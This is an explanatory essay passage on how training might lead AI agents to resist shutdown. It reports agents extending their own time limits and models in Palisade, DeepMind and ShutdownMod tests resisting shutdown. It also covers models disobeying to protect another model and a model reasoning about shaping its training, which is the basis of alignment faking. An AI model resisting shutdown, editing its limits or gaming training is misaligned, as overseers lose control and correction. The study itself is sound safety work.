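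*MiMo-V2.6* includes compaction in training. A run can contain several separate stretches of conversation, which share the reward for the final result. An agent trained this way has less reason to treat a full context window as the end of the run.

### Limits the agent can change

In the cases so far, the agent could finish before a limit but could not change it. If the time limit is a number in a file that the agent can edit, or a timer that it can switch off, the limit is behavior-contingent no matter how the steps are counted. Training can then push the agent to make the run last longer instead of finishing sooner.

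Suppose eight runs of a coding task have a one-hour limit. In two, the agent raises the limit to ten hours and then fixes the bug. Of the other six, three succeed, one fails and two run out of time. If a timeout scores 0, the mean is 5/8, or 0.625. The two runs with the raised limit each get an advantage of +0.375, while the other six average −0.125. GRPO applies a run's advantage to everything the model wrote in that run, so the command that raised the limit becomes more likely along with the code that fixed the bug.

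Masking the timeouts weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the average also excludes the timeouts, it rises to 5/6. The two runs still get +0.17 each, while the other six average −0.06, so the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.22.

Training can reinforce extending a limit only if the agent tries it, and agents sometimes do. The agent in *The AI Scientist*, for example, tried to extend the time limits on its experiments instead of making them run faster. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, recommends strict sandboxing, including limits on storage and on the number of processes.

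The agent also has to be unable to change the limit. Anthropic originally ran its harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its commands, in the same container as the code the agent wrote. It later moved the harness out of that container, mainly to make failures easier to recover from and to protect passwords. A timer in a separate harness is also much harder for the agent to edit.

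Engineers can check before training starts whether an agent could change its own limits. Xiaomi had agents search its training environments for ways to cheat, then fixed the problems they found. During the final training, its monitoring detected cheating in fewer than 2% of runs. A similar search could include attempts to extend the time limit, which a check for leaked answers might miss.

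## Whether avoidance can arise without avoidable cut-offs in training

Training puts no direct pressure on an agent to avoid cut-offs if the agent can't change its chance of being cut off. After training, the agent may still avoid shutdown the first time it can reach an off switch, because a habit, goal or attitude it acquired for other reasons could lead it to do so.

### A habit of clearing obstacles

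Suppose random power failures are the only cut-offs in the warehouse robot's training, and that a fallen crate sometimes blocks the aisle. The robot loses 0.1 in effort if it pushes the crate aside and earns 1 for the box behind it, so it gains 0.9 more than if it leaves the crate and earns nothing on that job. It therefore learns to push crates reliably. After training, a supervisor tries to stop the robot by lowering a barrier across the aisle. If the robot's network responds to the barrier as it does to a crate, the robot will push the barrier too, even though nothing it did in training ever changed its chance of being cut off.

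Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, proposed an explanation like this for language models. In its first shutdown test, models learned partway through a set of math problems that their computer was about to shut down. According to the news site DIGIT, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it, and two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did so at least once. Palisade hypothesized that reinforcement learning on math and coding problems may reward models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions exactly.

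One could reply that a blocked aisle is effectively a cut-off, because a stuck robot loses the same rewards as one that has been switched off. The claim would then cover Palisade's hypothesis, but it would rule out very little, since nearly every useful task has obstacles. A more practical reply is that training can limit the robot's habit of getting past obstacles. If the robot also meets barriers in training and gets more reward by stopping at them, training favors a network that distinguishes barriers from crates.

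### From a goal to staying on

An agent might also avoid shutdown because it has a goal and can see that it won't reach that goal while switched off. Omohundro and Bostrom raised this concern, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The theorems concern which behavior is optimal under most reward functions in an environment with a finite number of states.

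Suppose an agent can either enter an off state or go into a room with two spots where it can stay for good. It maximizes its long-run average reward, which depends only on where it ends up. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six ways. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 99 places to stay instead of two, the off state would be best in only 1% of assignments.

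This calculation draws the off state's reward from the same distribution as every other state's, rather than setting the value of being off to zero. Being off is usually not the best option because it is only one state among many. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that many models of decision-making represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent would choose it only under a very particular reward function.

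Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." The hazard formula also requires that shutdown be avoidable, but the theorem requires this where the agent acts and does not involve training. The theorem describes optimal policies, whereas a real agent has learned from a limited set of situations and may act badly in a new one. It also gives every assignment of rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, though they suspect that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

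Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, bring training into the argument. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, in the form of a reward function, and that every goal consistent with its training behavior is equally likely. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

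The agent in the theorem faces a choice that never came up in training. It can shut down or continue, and both options lead to new states. Suppose its learned goal gives a reward of 10 for the shutdown state, which the agent can visit only once, and 1 per visit to another new state, which the agent reaches on its third step and can then stay in. All other states give 0. With γ = 0.9, and counting from the next step, continuing is worth 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and continuing is worth 81, so the agent continues. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the agent's training just as well as the original.

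Every goal that favors shutdown has a counterpart that favors staying on for each new state the agent can keep returning to, as long as the repeated visits count for more than a single immediate one. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals favor staying on, which is 90% if n is nine. Random crashes affect this result only by lowering the effective discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay counts toward n if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. If crashes lower the effective discount factor to 0.81, the agent has to reach it within eight.

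If its assumptions hold, this theorem shows that an agent can avoid shutdown even if it never met avoidable cut-offs in training. Besides the random choice of goal, the assumptions include rewards that are never negative, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it knew in training. Krakovna and Kramar invite others to relax these assumptions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects mainly to the theorem's random choice of goal. Trained networks learn features that new situations share with old ones, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honor requests may honor a request to shut down. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that avoidance requires avoidable cut-offs in training, because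 a habit of pushing crates aside can also carry over to new situations through shared features.

The same paper discusses a theorem of Thornley's that needs no random choice of goal. The theorem is about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to stop others from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, doesn't mind having interfered with the button, and has preferences that meet some standard conditions, it will try to stop others from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* responds that the theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, an agent can learn from a shutdown request that someone thinks it is dangerous to continue, and it may also care about doing what people ask.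 If that is right, an agent's response to its first off switch depends on how far training has taught it to respect requests, and may have little to do with the hazards it faced in training.

### Shutdown tests and the wording of instructions

Palisade later repeated its test on thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions did not tell them to allow it. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that it should allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished. It resisted in 2% when told to put shutdown ahead of everything else.

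Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers first. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
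| A statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No mention of shutdown, which comes only after the task is done | 100% |

With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish a task under conflicting instructions, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well, even in the DeepMind version of the test, so small differences in phrasing clearly affect compliance.

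The perfect compliance after the task is done is evidence against survival as an end in itself, but it does not by itself show whether a model learned avoidance from avoidable cut-offs. If a model had learned it that way, on tasks that rewarded only a finished answer, it would have no more reward to lose after finishing, so V and B would both be zero and the hazard formula would predict no resistance. A model that works out on the spot that it can't finish while switched off would also comply then.

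A small informal follow-up to Palisade's first test tried to separate finishing the task from surviving as possible reasons for resisting shutdown. It was based on a suspicion that models behave as if a hidden grader were scoring them, as in training. The new instructions said that after a shutdown notice, the model would earn points for the shutdown happening and none for further answers. o3 and o4-mini then resisted in 0 of 100 runs each, and codex-mini in 1 of 100. When a second version added that the model would never run again, o3 and codex-mini resisted in 0 of 100 runs each, and o4-mini in 2 of 100.

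The author had adjusted the wording by trial and error on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3's result is cleaner. With zero cases in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the difference between zero and two could easily be chance. The instructions also rewarded shutdown, so the test could detect a wish to survive only if it outweighed the points. Within those limits, the threat of never running again made little difference, but explaining the scoring seems to have made a large one, since codex-mini had resisted in 12 of 100 runs under Palisade's original instructions.

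Some AI safety researchers reply that the task-completion explanation describes what worries them. A model that resists shutdown to finish its work has reasoned that it must keep running to achieve a goal. It could reason the same way about each new goal it receives, without any lasting wish to survive. Defenders of the DeepMind interpretation answer that a prompt that sets a goal can also include instructions for when to give it up, which wouldn't work for a goal the model acquired in training. Neither position depends on avoidable cut-offs in training. Much of the dispute is about whether such instructions will keep working as models get better at long tasks.

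### Newer tests with a way to verify the request

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in newer models. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding agents at work and collected 63,000 responses in all from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions).

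The last column of the Terminal-Bench results below comes from a separate test without signatures. In that test, the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
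| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore probably suspicion, and a model may be right to ignore an unsigned request. But suspicion can't explain all of it, because in 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine.

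The wording of the requests gives some evidence about motives. A notice that the task had been canceled produced the lowest failure rate in all three sets, as one would expect if the failures came mainly from a drive to finish the task. On SWE-chat, the plain request to stop now, which didn't mention terminating the model, had a failure rate of 2.7%, while a manager's emergency halt that did mention it had a rate of 0.4%. If the failures came from fear of termination, the emergency halt should have had the higher rate. The models' stated reasons also suggest a drive to finish, although a stated reason isn't always the real one. On SWE-chat, models said that the task came first in 25.8% of the failures and that the work was nearly finished in 8.0%.

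The effect of timing is less consistent across benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked near the middle and then fell. The hazard formula would predict the SWE-bench rise for a model trained on finished work, because V rises as the reward gets closer. A model reasoning about its current task would also have more reason to continue near the end.

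One request told the model that it had used 95% of its token budget and should terminate immediately. Without signatures, models failed to obey this request more often than any other, in 20.6% of cases on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3 responded to such a request with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Training under a token limit rewards hurrying, even when the agent can't change the limit. Training with an exogenous cut-off could therefore teach an agent a habit that later looks like resistance to shutdown.

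That remains a guess, because the cut-offs in these models' training are not public. The same lack of information affects every test described so far. To determine whether avoidable cut-offs caused a model's resistance, an outside researcher would need to know which cut-offs the model met in training and whether its actions changed their probability. Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only goals given to the models in context. An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

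### Attitudes from text and fine-tuning data

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. That text contains many characters who don't want to die, including fictional computers. Predicting the next word has no effect on how long a run lasts, so this stage can't create direct pressure to avoid a cut-off. The model may still draw on those characters when someone later tells it it is about to be shut down.

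This might explain a result that Fortune (2026) reported. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other model. Neither a learned fear of cut-offs nor a drive to finish the task predicts this, because the shutdown wouldn't have ended their own runs and preventing it meant disobeying the task's instructions. Loyalty copied from human writing is a plausible explanation, but training in teams could also have taught the models to keep their partners running. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the researchers didn't control how the models were trained.

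Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, did control the data. They automatically searched for small sets of training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behavior unexpectedly. Resisting shutdown was one of the eight behaviors they searched for. Each set contained about 150 prompts with answers, and they used it to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by training it a little further to imitate those answers.

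To measure resistance, they gave the model 80 prompts, most of which told it that someone was going to shut down, pause or replace it. A second model scored each reply from 0, for no resistance, to 1, for clear resistance such as bargaining or trying to delay the decision. Before fine-tuning, the average score was below 0.06. The search found 6,575 sets that raised their target behavior, including more than 500 for each of the eight behaviors. Across all the behaviors, 72% of the sets had the same effect on all five other models tested.

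This is the best evidence that talk of resisting shutdown can arise without avoidable cut-offs. The models before and after fine-tuning differ only in the added data, and imitating written answers involves no rewards and no runs that an agent could prolong. Both models had the same earlier training, so that training can't explain the difference by itself.

The effects were often modest, though. A set could qualify with as few as three replies out of 80 showing the behavior, if the average score also rose clearly above the original model's. Some sets lost their effect when the researchers trained on them again. The model had only one turn to reply and no tools, so the test measured what it said about shutdown, not whether it would act.

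In a study with human readers, Ye and colleagues used 64 of the sets, eight for each behavior, and found that 67% of them raised resistance to shutdown. They also offer a less dramatic explanation for this resistance. They believe fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. If so, the new data may have done little more than remove the stock answer, and what the model said instead would have come from its earlier training.

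### Models that reason about their own training

A model can reason about its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports an example from ordinary behavioral tests by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. It sometimes reasoned, for instance, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later.

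An update happens after the run rather than cutting it off, so the hazard formula gives a model no reason to protect itself from updates. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to reason at length about how its work would be graded. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training would not change those goals.

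Suppose a model is already inclined to avoid shutdown and expects training to correct any resistance it shows. If it never resists during training, no update will weaken the inclination. The usual check for direct pressure would then be unreliable, because an engineer who studied the records would see no attempt to change the hazard and might conclude that the model had no tendency to avoid shutdown. Højmark and Newman didn't observe this, and their examples aren't about shutdown, but they show that a current model can, without prompting, reason in the way this would require.

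### Selection among whole models

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the ones that do best in tests. They also decide which models to retire and which to build on. These choices act on whole models based on their results, so they can make a behavior more common without any gradient update that favors it. The evolution strategy that learned to disable the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's gridworld does something similar within a single training process.

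Suppose one checkpoint in ten tends to keep working after a request to stop. The tests count unfinished work as a failure, so developers keep 50% of the checkpoints with this habit and 40% of the others. The share with the habit rises from 10% to 12.2% in one round. If each new generation inherits the habits of the checkpoints that were kept, the share reaches 51% after ten rounds.

A formula that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection gives the change in one round:

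change in share = Cov(w, z) / w̄

z is 1 for a checkpoint with the habit and 0 for one without it, w is the checkpoint's chance of surviving the selection, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely two quantities vary together. In this example, the change is 0.009 / 0.41, or 2.2 percentage points. If developers chose checkpoints at random, the covariance would be zero, and the habit would become more or less common only by luck.

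Selection favors avoidance only if avoidance affects which models survive. The same condition applies to a single run, but here the relevant stops can happen in tests or in everyday use. A developer could therefore make every cut-off in training exogenous and still end up selecting models that resist being stopped.

Selection can also work against avoidance. Biyani and colleagues suggest that developers use shutdown tests to screen models before release. This screening favors models that always comply, but it also favors models that comply only when they recognize a test. To see how recognizable their tests were, the researchers asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. It was 0.79 for the tests based on real developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts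 of actual use, so a model that complied only when it recognized a test would be less likely to pass those.

No published study appears to have measured whether selection between checkpoints makes shutdown avoidance more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research et al., 2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If resistance to shutdown increased during a training run, developers could use a similar method to investigate whether the increase came from episodes in which resisting had prevented a cut-off.
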